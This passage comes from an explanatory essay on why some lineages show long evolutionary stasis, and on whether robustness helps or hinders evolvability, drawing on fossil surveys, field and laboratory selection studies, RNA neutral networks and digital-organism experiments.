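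The calculation assumes that selection keeps acting in the same direction and that heritable variance does not run out. The second assumption is more plausible than it seems because mutation adds new variance. Breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil content in 1896, and the maize was still responding a century later.

Even without selection, lineages should drift further than many of them have. The expected squared change from drift, in standard deviations, is the heritability times the number of generations divided by the size of the breeding population. With a heritability of 0.4 and a breeding population of 10,000 over 1.3 million generations, this is 0.4 × 1,300,000 / 10,000 = 52, or a typical change of about seven standard deviations. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has bred coelacanths to measure heritability or knows how large their ancestral populations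 were.

Animals and plants seem able to change far more than they have, which biologists call the paradox of stasis. *Dramatic evolution of body length due to postembryonic changes in cell size* points out that the puzzle applies to living species as well as fossils, since geneticists keep finding living species that look alike but separated long ago.

### How common is stasis?

Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould made stasis a central topic in palaeontology with a 1972 essay. They claimed that species change little after they appear in the fossil record, and that most change happens in short pulses, when one lineage splits from another. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium and contrasted it with the slow, continuous transformation that they thought most palaeontologists expected to find. Their main examples were Eldredge's trilobites, extinct sea animals with jointed shells,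 and Gould's land snails from Bermuda.

Their explanation was close to Waddington's. Following the biologist Ernst Mayr, they supposed that the genes of a species form a balanced system that resists change, and that only a small, isolated population could escape it. Later research did not support Mayr's mechanism, and most biologists have dropped it. In 1987 Douglas Futuyma gave a better reason to link change with splitting. Populations often adapt to local conditions, but then they die out, or interbreeding with the rest of the species dilutes the new form. A population that becomes a separate species no longer interbreeds with the others, so it can keep its adaptations. The changes need not happen at the split, which only makes them last long enough for palaeontologists to find. Futuyma's idea is hard to test directly.

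Scientists have not settled whether evolutionary change comes in pulses when lineages split. Alan Cheetham's bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, were for decades the best evidence that it does, but a new analysis in 2020 found that the result depended on how researchers handle missing data. Gene Hunt estimated the share of body-size change that occurred at splits in a genus of deep-sea ostracods, which are tiny shelled crustaceans, and the plausible values ranged from almost none to almost all.

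The claim about stasis within species is easier to check. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted three statistical models to 251 fossil sequences from 53 lineages, including microscopic plankton, molluscs and mammals. Each sequence had between 6 and 114 samples. The models were a steady trend, a random walk, and stasis, meaning fluctuation around a fixed value. Stasis was the best fit for just under half the sequences, a random walk for about as many, and a trend for only 5%.

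Two larger surveys, one by Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard (2015) and one by Kjetil Voje (2016), gave slightly less support to stasis, though they share some of their sequences. The 2015 survey, *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis*, added models in which a lineage switches from one pattern to another.

| Survey | Sequences | Stasis throughout | Random walk or a mixed pattern | Steady trend |
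|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 251 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 2015 | 709 | 38% | 53% | 9% |
| 2016 | 450 | 34% | 54% | 12% |

Including sequences with stasis for only part of their length raises the figure in the 2015 survey to 63%. Stasis becomes less common as sequences get longer, so a trait that holds steady for half a million years may well change over five million.

Researchers dispute how far to trust these numbers. Rocks record time unevenly, and *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* shows with simulated deposits that neighbouring samples can be less than a thousand years apart or more than half a million. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, finds that Hunt's method can overestimate or underestimate a trend when measurement errors are realistic. Lieberman and Strotz (2025) defend punctuated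 equilibrium in *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, arguing that most recent challenges to it come from changed definitions of stasis rather than new data. Anderson and Allmon (2025), in *Punctuated equilibria remains the dominant pattern of morphospecies origin*, also defend the original claim.

Lieberman and Strotz are right that the definition of stasis matters. Stasis is very common if it means that a lineage ends up roughly where it began, but it accounts for only a third to a half of cases if it means fluctuation around one fixed value, as in the surveys. Sustained trends are rare under either definition, whereas the response equation predicts that they would be widespread if selection kept pushing in one direction.

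### An optimum that moves within limits

The calculation that gave ten standard deviations assumed a constant push. If the trait instead has a best value, an optimum, the push could weaken as the population approaches it. If the gradient is 0.05 for every standard deviation of distance, a population two standard deviations away is under a gradient of 0.1, as before, and moves 0.04 standard deviations in the first generation, or 2% of the gap. Each later generation closes 2% of the remaining gap, so the population covers half of the distance in about 34 generations and nearly all of it in 250. After those 250 generations, the average has moved by about two standard deviations and has nearly stopped, whereas the constant push moved it by ten.

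Selection of this kind is called stabilising once the population is near the optimum, because it favours intermediate individuals. A fixed optimum would easily explain stasis, but the optimum for most traits must change as climate, food and enemies change over thousands of years. Tests on fossil sequences have not supported the idea that populations in stasis usually stay around a fixed optimum. Fossils also seldom record a population approaching an optimum, since samples are usually at least a few hundred generations apart. In a lake deposit with yearly layers, however, Hunt, Michael Bell and Matthew Travis (2008) could follow a lineage of sticklebacks as it lost its bony armour after entering the lake.

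In *Resolving the Paradox of Stasis* (2007), Suzanne Estes and Stevan Arnold looked for a model that fits evolutionary change over both short and long times. They used the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich's large collection of measured changes in average traits, which covered intervals from a few generations to ten million. They compared six models, using realistic values for heritability and selection from living populations. Drift alone did not fit the data, and neither did an optimal trait value that wandered at random or moved steadily in one direction. The model that fit had an optimum that could shift only within fixed limits. Populations could follow it quickly, so traits changed fast over short periods but never moved far.

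Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, extended this work with more than 8,000 measurements of body size in mammals, birds, lizards and snakes, drawn from historical records of living populations, fossils, and comparisons between species. Over intervals of up to about a million years, body size often changed quickly, but the changes did not accumulate, much as Estes and Arnold had found. Over intervals from one million to 360 million years, the differences between relatives grew with time. The model that best fit the whole range combined fluctuations within limits with rare, large bursts. Uyeda and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations come from local shifts within a stable way of life, and that the bursts mark permanent moves to a new one.

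Landis and Schraiber reached a similar view of vertebrate body size in *Pulsed evolution shaped modern vertebrate body sizes* (2017), using models borrowed from the study of stock prices. The pattern is therefore fairly secure for size, but its cause is less certain. In *want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011), on the site Why Evolution Is True, the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne was not convinced by the explanation that Uyeda's team offered, and he wanted to see the pattern in traits other than size. *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts* raises the possibility that large changes are missing from the record partly because of extinction. When an optimum moves a long way, a population that cannot keep up may die out before it makes the change.

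### Selection in living populations

All of this evidence for selection is inferred from patterns of change. Selection is harder to measure directly, and *Non-local competition drives both rapid divergence and prolonged stasis* describes the direct evidence for stabilising selection in the wild as "far from overwhelming", although biologists often appeal to such selection.

Stroud, Moore and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Fluctuating selection maintains distinct species phenotypes in an ecological community*, using four species of *Anolis* lizard that live side by side in Florida. They caught, measured and released lizards, then returned repeatedly over about two and a half years to see which had survived. When they related survival to body form across the whole community over the full period, each species' average form was near a peak of survival, and lizards with forms between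 those of two species survived poorly. But when they split the period into shorter stretches, they rarely found stabilising selection. Selection favoured different directions in different stretches, and sometimes none, so the peaks appeared only when the stretches were combined.

The lizard study explains why earlier fieldworkers, who usually watched for a season or two, so often failed to find the stabilising selection that theory required. However, it covers only a few generations and measures survival, not the number of offspring. Extending its result to a million years requires taking on faith that the fitness peaks do not move.

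Another experiment links selection in one species to the evolutionary history of a whole family. The wing shape of fruit flies has changed remarkably little across the family, although every aspect of it shows heritable variation. In *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*, Brändén and De Lisle (2026) put each test fly in a vial with a brown-eyed rival of the same sex and a brown-eyed mate. They removed the adults after two days and later counted the offspring of each eye colour, 91,632 across the experiment, to measure how well each test fly had done against its rival. They also marked twelve points on the test flies' wings and calculated how far each wing departed from the average shape.

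Flies with unusual wings had fewer offspring, whichever way the wings were unusual, and the effect was about ten times as strong in males. The wings themselves probably did not cause the loss, because the flies had lived in laboratory vials for more than 500 generations and hardly needed to fly well. Twenty-nine flies lacked crossveins, the defect that Waddington had bred for, and showed no detectable loss of offspring. Brändén and De Lisle think that the genetic variants that distort wing shape also do harm elsewhere in the body, and that selection against this harm keeps the wings in shape as a by-product. They call this apparent stabilising selection.

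They then asked whether selection of the measured strength could explain the small differences between species. When drift pushes lineages apart and selection pulls them back, the variance among species levels off at *G*/(2*αN*), where *G* is the heritable variance, *α* is the strength of selection and *N* is the effective population size, roughly the number of individuals that breed. With their measured *α*, an *N* of 140 reproduces the observed differences, and values up to about 5,000 fit within the uncertainty. Without stabilising selection, *N* would have to be nearly 20 million to match them.

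Some estimates for wild fruit flies are in the low hundreds, but others exceed a million. The model also assumes one optimal wing for the whole family, which Brändén and De Lisle call untenable, and it implies that a lineage loses half of any departure from that optimum within about 4,000 generations. Close relatives would then be no more alike than distant ones, but in fact they are more alike. A moving optimum, as in the models of Estes and Arnold, might fix both problems. The experiment does show that selection only half as strong as the average reported for wild animals and plants is enough to hold a variable trait in place for a very long time.

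### Why variation still matters

Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, found that traits with higher evolvability differed more between populations and, to a lesser extent, between species. This held in two datasets, one of fossils and one of living organisms. It is unexpected if selection holds a form still, because a trait with less heritable variation would take longer to reach its optimum but would still get there, so the amount of variation ought to matter little over long periods. They measured evolvability as the heritable variance divided by the square of the trait's average, which allows an elephant's leg to be compared with a flower's petal. For example, a fin that averages 10 centimetres and has a heritable variance of 0.1 square centimetres has an evolvability of 0.1/100, or 0.1%.

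A finding like this could mean that lineages lack the variation to respond to selection. Holstad and colleagues tested several explanations and rejected them in favour of one in which the optimum fluctuates quickly but does not drift away over time. With the numbers used above, a trait that closes 2% of the gap to a new optimum each generation covers about 87% of it in a hundred generations. A trait with a quarter of the heritable variance closes 0.5% each generation and covers about 39%. If the optimum stayed fixed for ten thousand generations, both traits would reach it and the difference between them would disappear. If it swings back after a hundred, the more variable trait moves further each time, so populations sampled at different moments differ more in that trait.

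*Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms*, an earlier study of a genus of flowering vines, points out that this explanation needs very weak selection, because with selection of ordinary strength any trait with measurable variation should keep up. The study also suggests that the usable variation may be much smaller than the measured variation, for instance because a variant that improves one trait damages another. James Stroud, who did not take part in the 2024 study, suggested to Georgia Tech that when selection keeps reversing, this may itself increase the heritable variation in a trait. If so, evolvability would partly result from past fluctuations rather than control how the trait responds to them.

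In Holstad and colleagues' work, constraint has a real but limited role. Variation affects how closely a population follows a moving optimum, and so how much it fluctuates. The effect is weaker among species than among populations, which would be unexpected if a shortage of variation kept lineages in place over geological time. Christophe Pélabon, one of the team, told Norwegian SciTech News in *Unlocking the secrets of evolution* (2024) that past optima seem to have been relatively stable, and that climate change may now move them faster than some species can follow.

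### Sheldon's generalists

The palaeontologist Peter Sheldon proposed in 1996 that unstable surroundings produce stasis. He named the model "plus ça change", after the French saying that the more things change, the more they stay the same. In a shallow sea, for example, temperature, saltiness and depth may swing widely over thousands of years, and a lineage that adapts closely to one phase is poorly suited to the next. Over millions of years, the survivors will mostly be generalists whose form works tolerably in every phase, so further swings put no consistent pressure on them to change. When conditions finally exceed what the generalists can bear, they either change abruptly or die out. In steadier places, such as the deep sea, lineages can follow small, slow shifts, so gradual evolution should be more common.

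Sheldon's model adds a sorting of lineages to selection within a population. Some of the constancy exists because lineages that kept changing did not last. Turner likewise lists the different extinction risks of specialists and generalists among the possible explanations of stasis, along with the tendency of species to move with their habitat when the climate shifts.

*Bone Histology Reveals a High Environmental and Metabolic Plasticity* describes a generalist Triassic amphibian whose lineage kept the same form for a long time, although its bone tissue shows that individuals grew differently in different conditions. Flexible growth may have let the lineage cope with those conditions without evolving. The case counts against the assumption that a constant form implies development that is insensitive to the environment.

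The fossil evidence for Sheldon's model is suggestive at best. He had earlier followed eight trilobite lineages through about three million years of Ordovician mudstone in Wales and found that their tail shields gained ribs little by little, which shows that gradual change happens. Hunt found some evidence that trends are more frequent in plankton than in sea-floor animals, as the model would predict if open water is the steadier environment. But only about a dozen of Hunt's 251 sequences showed a trend.

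Living fossils give mixed support for a link between changeable habitats and stable form. Tadpole shrimps, which live in pools that dry up, and horseshoe crabs, which spawn on beaches between the tides, both fit well. The coelacanth *Latimeria* lives in deep, fairly steady water and fits badly, unless its ancestors acquired their form elsewhere and the deep water is only a refuge.

### Unable to change, or always returning?

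For most traits that biologists have studied, stasis seems to occur because populations keep returning to the same form, not because they can't change. Almost any trait responds to selective breeding, and wild populations often change fast over decades. The best models of long-term change let populations evolve quickly but keep them within limits set by an optimum. A single fixed optimum is too simple, though. The lizards' fitness peaks existed only as an average over shifting conditions, and Estes and Arnold needed an optimum that moves within a bounded region.

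Development still shapes what happens inside those bounds. Brändén and De Lisle could not use selection to explain why some aspects of the fly wing vary a lot in every species and others hardly vary, and they think development is the more likely reason. Their finding also makes the two explanations harder to separate. If wings keep their shape because the variants that distort them do damage elsewhere in the body, then selection removes those variants, but development links the wing's shape to the damage.

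None of these studies concerned a living fossil, and most covered far shorter times than the 148 million years of *Limulus*, so something stronger than an ordinary optimum may hold the most constant forms still. In coelacanths, the list of parts has been far more constant than their proportions. Waddington's canalization would apply more naturally to whether a bone is present than to how long it is, since a part that development reliably builds shows little variation for selection to use. Development might therefore keep the list of parts constant while selection adjusts their sizes. This is only a guess, and the fused skull joint of the Swiss coelacanths shows that the list could still change.

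## Does robustness make a lineage less able to evolve?

Robustness might make a lineage less able to adapt, because selection acts on differences between individuals and robustness reduces them. If living fossils are unusually robust, we would expect them to adapt slowly to a new climate or predator. But every living species descends from a long line of ancestors that kept their bodies working and also adapted, so the two abilities must be compatible to some degree.

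Some kinds of robustness clearly slow adaptation. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, 2006) gives the example of the proofreading and repair that cells carry out when they copy DNA. These prevent useful mutations along with harmful ones, and a lineage that copied its genes without error would get no new variants. (A later section covers whether error correction would do the same to an AI regime.) Gene duplication can either slow adaptation or help it, because a spare copy of a gene can hide a useful mutation in the other copy but can also take on a new function while the original does the old job.

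Most of the debate concerns mutational robustness, in which mutations occur at the usual rate but the phenotype does not respond to them.

### Robust genotypes and robust phenotypes

In *Robustness and evolvability*, Andreas Wagner (2008) argued that the conflict disappears once we separate the robustness of a single genotype from the robustness of a phenotype that many genotypes share. He studied RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds back on itself where its letters pair up. He treated the sequence of letters as the genotype and the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, as the phenotype. Computers can predict the structure from the sequence, so he could study tens of thousands of RNAs.

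*The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports that the 1.1 trillion possible sequences for a 20-letter strand form only 11,218 structures. Just a tenth of those structures account for 95% of the sequences.

Wagner defined both properties by looking at one-letter mutants, the sequences that differ from a given sequence in exactly one letter.

| | Robustness | Evolvability |
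|---|---|---|
| Genotype (one sequence) | Share of its one-letter mutants that keep its structure | Number of different new structures among its one-letter mutants |
| Phenotype (one structure) | That share, averaged over all the sequences that form the structure | Number of different new structures one letter away from any of those sequences |

A sequence of 10 letters, each of which can change into any of the other three, has 30 one-letter mutants. If its robustness is 0.2, then six of these mutants keep its structure and 24 change it. If its robustness is 0.8, then 24 keep the structure and six change it. So for a single sequence, more robustness means that fewer one-letter changes produce a new structure.

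Selection does not remove the 24 mutants that keep the structure, however, so they reproduce and mutate in turn. After many generations, the population contains many different sequences with the same structure. Biologists call a set of such sequences, linked by single-letter changes that preserve the structure, a neutral network. If the population has spread over 20 sequences with a robustness of 0.8, each has 6 altered mutants. That makes up to 120 in all, five times as many as one fragile sequence has, though the total is lower if the sequences share some mutants.

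A fragile population can also spread, and 20 sequences with a robustness of 0.2 would have up to 480 altered mutants. But only 6 of each fragile sequence's 30 mutants keep the structure, so the population spreads much more slowly than a robust one. Wagner's argument therefore depends on how far a population actually spreads.

Neutral networks exist because sequences with the same structure cluster together. Suppose that one in a thousand 10-letter sequences forms a certain structure. If those sequences were scattered at random, each mutant would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing its parent's structure, and nearly every sequence would have no mutants that share its structure. Mohanty, Greenbury and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve*, give a formula that roughly fits the robustness that biologists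 find in practice, 1 + log(*f*)/*L*. Here *f* is the fraction of sequences that form the structure, *L* is the length of the sequence, and the logarithm is to base 4 because RNA has four letters. In this example the formula gives about 0.5, so about 15 of the 30 mutants would keep the structure.

Wagner tested his argument on strands of 30 letters. He found one sequence for each of 75,000 structures and counted the different structures among its 90 one-letter mutants. More robust sequences tended to reach fewer new structures, with a rank correlation of −0.64 on a scale from −1 for a perfect inverse relationship to +1 for a perfect match. He then took the 25,000 most common structures, sampled 100 sequences from the network of each, and estimated how many new structures lay one letter away from the whole network. That number had a correlation of +0.55 with robustness.

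The second number needs some caution. Even a rare structure in Wagner's sample has about a trillion sequences, too many to check, so he counted the new structures around the 100 sampled sequences and multiplied by an estimate of the network's size. Larger networks also tend to be more robust, so part of the +0.55 comes from how he made the estimate. Multiplying is defensible because a larger network does have more neighbours, but an independent count would be stronger evidence. He checked overlap more directly. For the median structure, the 100 neighbourhoods together contained 60% as many different structures as they would have without any overlap. At that rate, the 120 altered mutants in the example would give about 72 different structures.

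Wagner also measured evolvability more strictly, by how easily a blind random walk from one structure finds a particular target structure. By that measure, robustness made no difference. Robustness can therefore put more forms within reach without making it easier to find the one that a new environment favours.

### When robustness speeds up adaptation

*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* describes Wagner's argument as being about the static structure of genotype space, which leaves out the dynamics of evolution. A large neutral network does little to help a population that has explored only a small part of it when the environment changes.

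Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, modelled an evolving population in which every genotype has the same robustness *q*, the fraction of mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. The other mutations lead to one of *K* new phenotypes, and the genotype determines which *K* of the *P* possible phenotypes these are. The environment then changes so that one of the *P* becomes the best. Draghi and colleagues measured evolvability by the average time until a mutation first produces that phenotype.

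A genotype can produce the new phenotype in one step only if that phenotype is among the *K* it can mutate to, which has probability *K*/*P*, or 5% when *K* = 5 and *P* = 100. A population with a single genotype will therefore probably have to wait until a neutral mutation brings the new phenotype within reach. With 20 genotypes, the chance that at least one is within reach is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Robustness lets those genotypes accumulate, but it also slows the last step. When a genotype within reach mutates, it produces the new phenotype with probability (1 − *q*)/*K*, which is 0.16 at a robustness of 0.2 and 0.04 at a robustness of 0.8.

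Because of this trade-off, the simulated populations adapted fastest at intermediate robustness. Populations with too little robustness held too few genotypes, and those with too much rarely produced a new phenotype. If *K* equals *P*, every genotype can reach every phenotype, so a variety of genotypes gives no advantage and robustness only slows adaptation. Robustness can speed adaptation only if *K* is smaller than *P*, and the level of robustness at which populations adapt fastest rises as *K*/*P* falls.

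RNA meets this condition easily. For simulated strands of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated *K* at about 19 and *P* at more than 60,000. The basic model assumes that a neutral mutation replaces all the phenotypes within reach. In RNA it replaces about 30% of them, but simulated RNA populations still adapted fastest at intermediate robustness.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee a benefit. In larger populations, or at higher mutation rates, the relationship shifts back towards the simple one in which robustness always slows adaptation, presumably because a large fragile population already contains some genotypes within reach of the best phenotype. The model also stops when that phenotype first appears, so it does not cover how a useful mutation then spreads.

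### Tests on enzymes, viruses and digital organisms

Proteins tolerate many mutations. According to *Epistasis as a Determinant of the HIV-1 Protease's Robustness to Mutation*, 84% of the single mutants of one viral enzyme and 65% of those of a bacterial regulatory protein still worked. Stability is part of the reason. A protein has to stay folded to work, and many mutations loosen the fold, so a protein with extra stability can tolerate more of them.

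In 2006 Jesse Bloom, Frances Arnold and colleagues reported that spare stability also helps enzymes to acquire new abilities. According to the summary in Elena and Sanjuán (2008), *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, more stable variants were both more robust to mutation and more likely to evolve new catalytic activities. The likely explanation is that a mutation that creates a new activity may also loosen the enzyme's fold, and only a stable enzyme survives that. This goes further than Wagner's argument, because it means a single robust genotype is more evolvable than a single fragile one. The enzyme studies also measured evolvability differently, counting only new functions that worked, while Wagner counted every new structure, including useless ones.

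Eric Hayden, Evandro Ferrada and Andreas Wagner (2011) used RNA enzymes to test whether neutral variation gives evolution a head start. According to Steinacher, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *Nonlinear Dynamics in Gene Regulation Promote Robustness and Evolvability*, a period of neutral evolution under one selection pressure made the enzymes evolve faster under a different one. Similarly, *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) reports that robustness increased the ability of laboratory populations of a virus to evolve heat tolerance.

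Elena and Sanjuán ran a longer test, with more mixed results, on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete in a virtual world. They evolved 180 lineages under different mutation rates and population sizes, which produced different levels of robustness. They kept the 62 lineages whose most common organism could perform all four rewarded logical tasks, then compared the most robust organism with the most fragile one.

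| Effect of a random mutation | Robust organism | Fragile organism |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 57% | 89% |
| Neutral | 40% | 10% |
| Beneficial | 3.3% | 0.5% |

They started 50 populations from each organism in a world that rewarded four additional tasks. At 0.3 mutations per genome, the fragile populations were ahead for about the first 500 units of the program's time, and then the robust ones overtook them. At a tenth of that mutation rate, the robust populations took about 6,500 units to catch up.

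The robust populations started more slowly even though 6.6% of the robust organism's mutations were beneficial in this new world, compared with 0.3% of the fragile one's. Elena and Sanjuán attribute this to harmful mutations, which do less damage in a robust organism, so selection takes longer to remove them. Because these organisms do not exchange genes, a beneficial mutation that arises alongside several mildly harmful ones is inherited with them and spreads more slowly.

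The results were less favourable to robustness in a complex world with 77 rewarded tasks. After 1,000 time units the fragile populations were ahead at every mutation rate, and after 50,000 the robust ones led only at high mutation rates. When Elena and Sanjuán repeated the test with all 62 organisms, the correlation between robustness and adaptation in the simple world settled at a weak 0.10 to 0.17. In the complex world it was slightly negative at the highest and lowest mutation rates and drifted to about zero at the middle rate.

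These experiments suggest that robustness often puts a population at a disadvantage early and helps it later, but the benefit is small and depends on the environment. All of the tests used molecules, viruses or software with short generations, and it is unclear how long the benefit would take to appear in an animal that breeds at fifty.

### Objections to Wagner's argument

Wagner treated every one-letter change as equally likely. But the four letters fall into two chemical pairs, and changes within a pair (transitions) are more common than changes between pairs (transversions), usually by a ratio of between 2.1 and 2.8 in real genomes. Partha and Raman (2014), in *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, repeated the analysis with transitions weighted more heavily.

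| Transitions per transversion | Average robustness of a structure | Correlation across sequences | Correlation across structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (all changes equally likely) | 0.32 | −0.75 | +0.68 |
| 2.5 (close to real genomes) | 0.39 | −0.76 | +0.49 |
| 10 | 0.42 | −0.76 | +0.39 |

The positive correlation between robustness and evolvability across structures persists but weakens as likely mutations get more weight, because those mutations preserve the structure more often. Partha and Raman also simulated populations of 100 identical sequences. After only ten generations, populations that started on a more robust structure had reached more new structures. Across 1,000 different structures, though, the common, robust ones had a weak advantage.

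Genotypes that produce the same phenotype also tend to cluster, which causes a further problem. *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness* (Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues, 2016) compares RNA and two models of protein shape with scrambled versions that keep the number of genotypes for each phenotype but assign them at random. The unscrambled versions were far more robust, enough for large neutral networks to form. But neighbouring genotypes on a network also tend to reach the same new phenotypes. A population spreads by single steps, so the phenotypes its 20 genotypes can reach will overlap much more than those of 20 genotypes picked at random from across the network, and the 72 structures in the earlier example are probably too many. However, sequences that fold also tend to have neighbours that fold, so fewer of their mutants are useless. Greenbury and colleagues conclude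 that clustering can both help and hinder evolvability.

Lenski and colleagues also question whether neutral mutations lead to anything useful. A mutation may be neutral because it changes something unimportant to the organism, whereas a mildly harmful mutation affects something important. Experiments with digital organisms have shown that mildly harmful mutations can lead to new adaptations before selection removes them.

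Mayer and Hansen made a more basic objection in a 2017 paper that called the paradox "restored". They generated many random genotype–phenotype maps. Within a single map, the more robust phenotypes were usually more evolvable, as Wagner had found. But maps with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability. They take each map to stand for one trait of an organism. On this reading, Wagner's result holds between the different states of one trait, but a trait that is robust in all its states is less evolvable than a fragile trait.

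Mayer and Hansen also point out that the kind of trait matters. Two RNA structures are either the same or different, but fin length is measured on a scale, and robustness in such a trait means that each mutation changes the value less. If mutations change fin length by half as much, they add only a quarter as much variance, because variance is proportional to the square of the change. Fin length therefore adapts more slowly when it is robust. They conclude that Wagner's positive relationship between robustness and evolvability rests on strict and somewhat unrealistic biological assumptions.

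Steinacher and colleagues found much the same for another trait on a scale, gene activity. They modelled millions of versions of two simple gene circuits and measured how widely activity varied among each version's mutants. When the gene responded fairly smoothly to its controlling protein, robustness and evolvability were almost perfectly opposed. When the response was more like a switch, some versions had both, because small changes did nothing to them and larger ones shifted the gene to a quite different level of activity. So the trade-off is not universal even for traits on a scale, although the versions that escaped it had low and noisy gene activity.

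Both arguments may apply to the coelacanth. Mayer and Hansen's objection fits the proportions of the body, which vary continuously. Wagner's argument fits traits that come in distinct states, such as whether a bone is present, and these traits have hardly changed since the Cretaceous. Even if the list of parts is robust, as guessed in the previous section, its constancy does not prove that the lineage lacked the variation to change it.

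### Conserved cores

Robustness in one part of an organism may free other parts to vary. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart argued this in *The Plausibility of Life* (2005). All animals share core processes, such as how cells signal to each other, move and build their internal skeletons, that have changed very little over hundreds of millions of years. Kirschner and Gerhart claim that most new anatomy comes from changes in when, where and how much an animal uses these processes. Since the processes adjust to their surroundings, one small genetic change can produce a body that works. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, for example, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit it without a separate mutation in each.

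Steven Frank's *Robustness and complexity* (2023) describes a similar idea that the engineer John Doyle developed for technology. Mobile phones have many kinds of hardware and run many kinds of software, but nearly all use a version of the same operating system core, Linux. A program can store data through the core without any information about the chip that will hold it. Chip makers and programmers can therefore change their designs independently, as long as the core stays the same. Doyle calls this an hourglass, with variety above and below a narrow waist. Frank's example from cells is ATP, a molecule that nearly all life uses to carry energy from food to the processes that need it.

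Embryos also show an hourglass pattern, in which the middle stages of development tend to differ less among related species than the early and late stages. A study of nematode worms found that proteins active in the middle stages have evolved more slowly than the others. That pattern is consistent with Kirschner and Gerhart's claim, but it could also arise simply because changes in the middle stages are usually fatal. It is hard to test whether a conserved core causes the variety around it, because there are no animals without such a core for comparison.

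Even if the claim is right, it cannot explain why some lineages are static, because coelacanths have the same core processes as mammals, and mammals have changed a great deal. A conserved core does show that a lineage can keep something fixed for a very long time and still be able to evolve.

### Can evolvability itself evolve?

Lineages might differ in evolvability because selection has favoured it in some of them. Draghi and Günter Wagner (2009) describe two reasons biologists have doubted this. First, selection favours traits that help an organism now, so it is unclear how it could favour one whose benefit comes later. Second, populations evolve and individuals do not, so some have argued that only competition between groups could raise evolvability.

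Draghi and Wagner (2008) answered that selection often prepares organisms for the future by storing information about the past. Whether it can favour evolvability is then an empirical question about how well past environments predict future ones. They also cited a 1981 model to reject the claim that selection for evolvability requires group selection. But in 2009 they admitted that the dispute seemed to persist because there were few concrete examples.

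In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey grew lineages of bacteria that repeatedly had to switch between making cellulose and not making it. Each switch needed a new mutation. When a lineage failed to produce the right mutant in time, the experimenters replaced it with a copy of a successful one. Some lineages eventually evolved a short stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, and these mutations switched them back and forth between the two states.

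This is strong evidence that evolvability can evolve, and the extra mutations fell mainly in the one place where they were useful. But the experiment's design favoured that outcome. The environment alternated between the same two conditions, so the past predicted the future almost perfectly, and the experimenters imposed the competition between lineages themselves. The bacteria also became much more evolvable without evolving new forms. Their long-term average would look something like stasis to a palaeontologist, and crocodile skulls similarly change quickly within a limited range.

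It is also uncertain whether selection favours robustness. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* calls it highly contested whether genes that hide variation evolved to do so, as the idea of canalization implies, or the buffering is a by-product of how biological networks fit together. The evidence is clearer for single proteins and viruses. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, report that at high mutation rates a robust virus population can outcompete a more fragile one that reproduces faster, because more of the robust population's offspring still work.

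Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, showed that robustness can arise without any direct benefit. They repeatedly mutated the gene for an enzyme and kept any version with at least 75% of the original activity. In one large population they tested 435 mutants every generation for 15 generations. In 22 others they tested only one mutant per generation, for 25 generations. At the end, 50% of random mutants from the large population still worked, against 39% from the small ones, and the enzymes in the large population were more stable. In a large, varied population, versions with many working neighbours leave more working offspring, so the population collects in the robust parts of its neutral network. A small population drifts over the network without this bias.

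A large lineage under constant selection could therefore become robust because it has stayed the same for so long. In that case, finding that a living fossil is robust would not show that robustness had kept it from changing. The simulations in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms* are consistent with this explanation. In one of their two environments, to which the population was apparently already well adapted, the most robust of eight variants took over in all 20 runs.

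### Frank's paradox of robustness

Robustness can also weaken the parts it protects. In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, Frank (2007) argued that once an organism has a mechanism that makes up for the failures of its parts, those parts tend to get worse over time, which he calls the paradox of robustness. For example, glasses and contact lenses make poor eyesight less of a handicap, so natural eyesight might decline over many generations even though people with lenses see better than ever.

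Frank's best illustration is data storage. Hard drives were once expensive, partly because a failed drive meant lost data, so each one had to be very reliable. Later systems, called RAID arrays, spread partly redundant copies of the data over many drives. If one drive fails, an operator replaces it while the system keeps running, and the system refills the new drive from the others. A failed drive now causes little trouble, so designers choose cheap drives that fail more often.

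For example, suppose a good drive has a 1% chance of failing in a given period and a cheap one has a 5% chance. In a system with one drive, the good drive lowers the risk of losing data by 4 percentage points. A system with full copies on two drives that fail independently loses data only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.25% with cheap drives and 0.01% with good ones. The good drives now lower the risk by only 0.24 points, so a designer who has to pay a lot more for them will buy the cheap ones. Two cheap drives are still four times as safe as a single good one. But if someone then removes the second drive, the risk rises to 5%, five times the risk with the original good drive.

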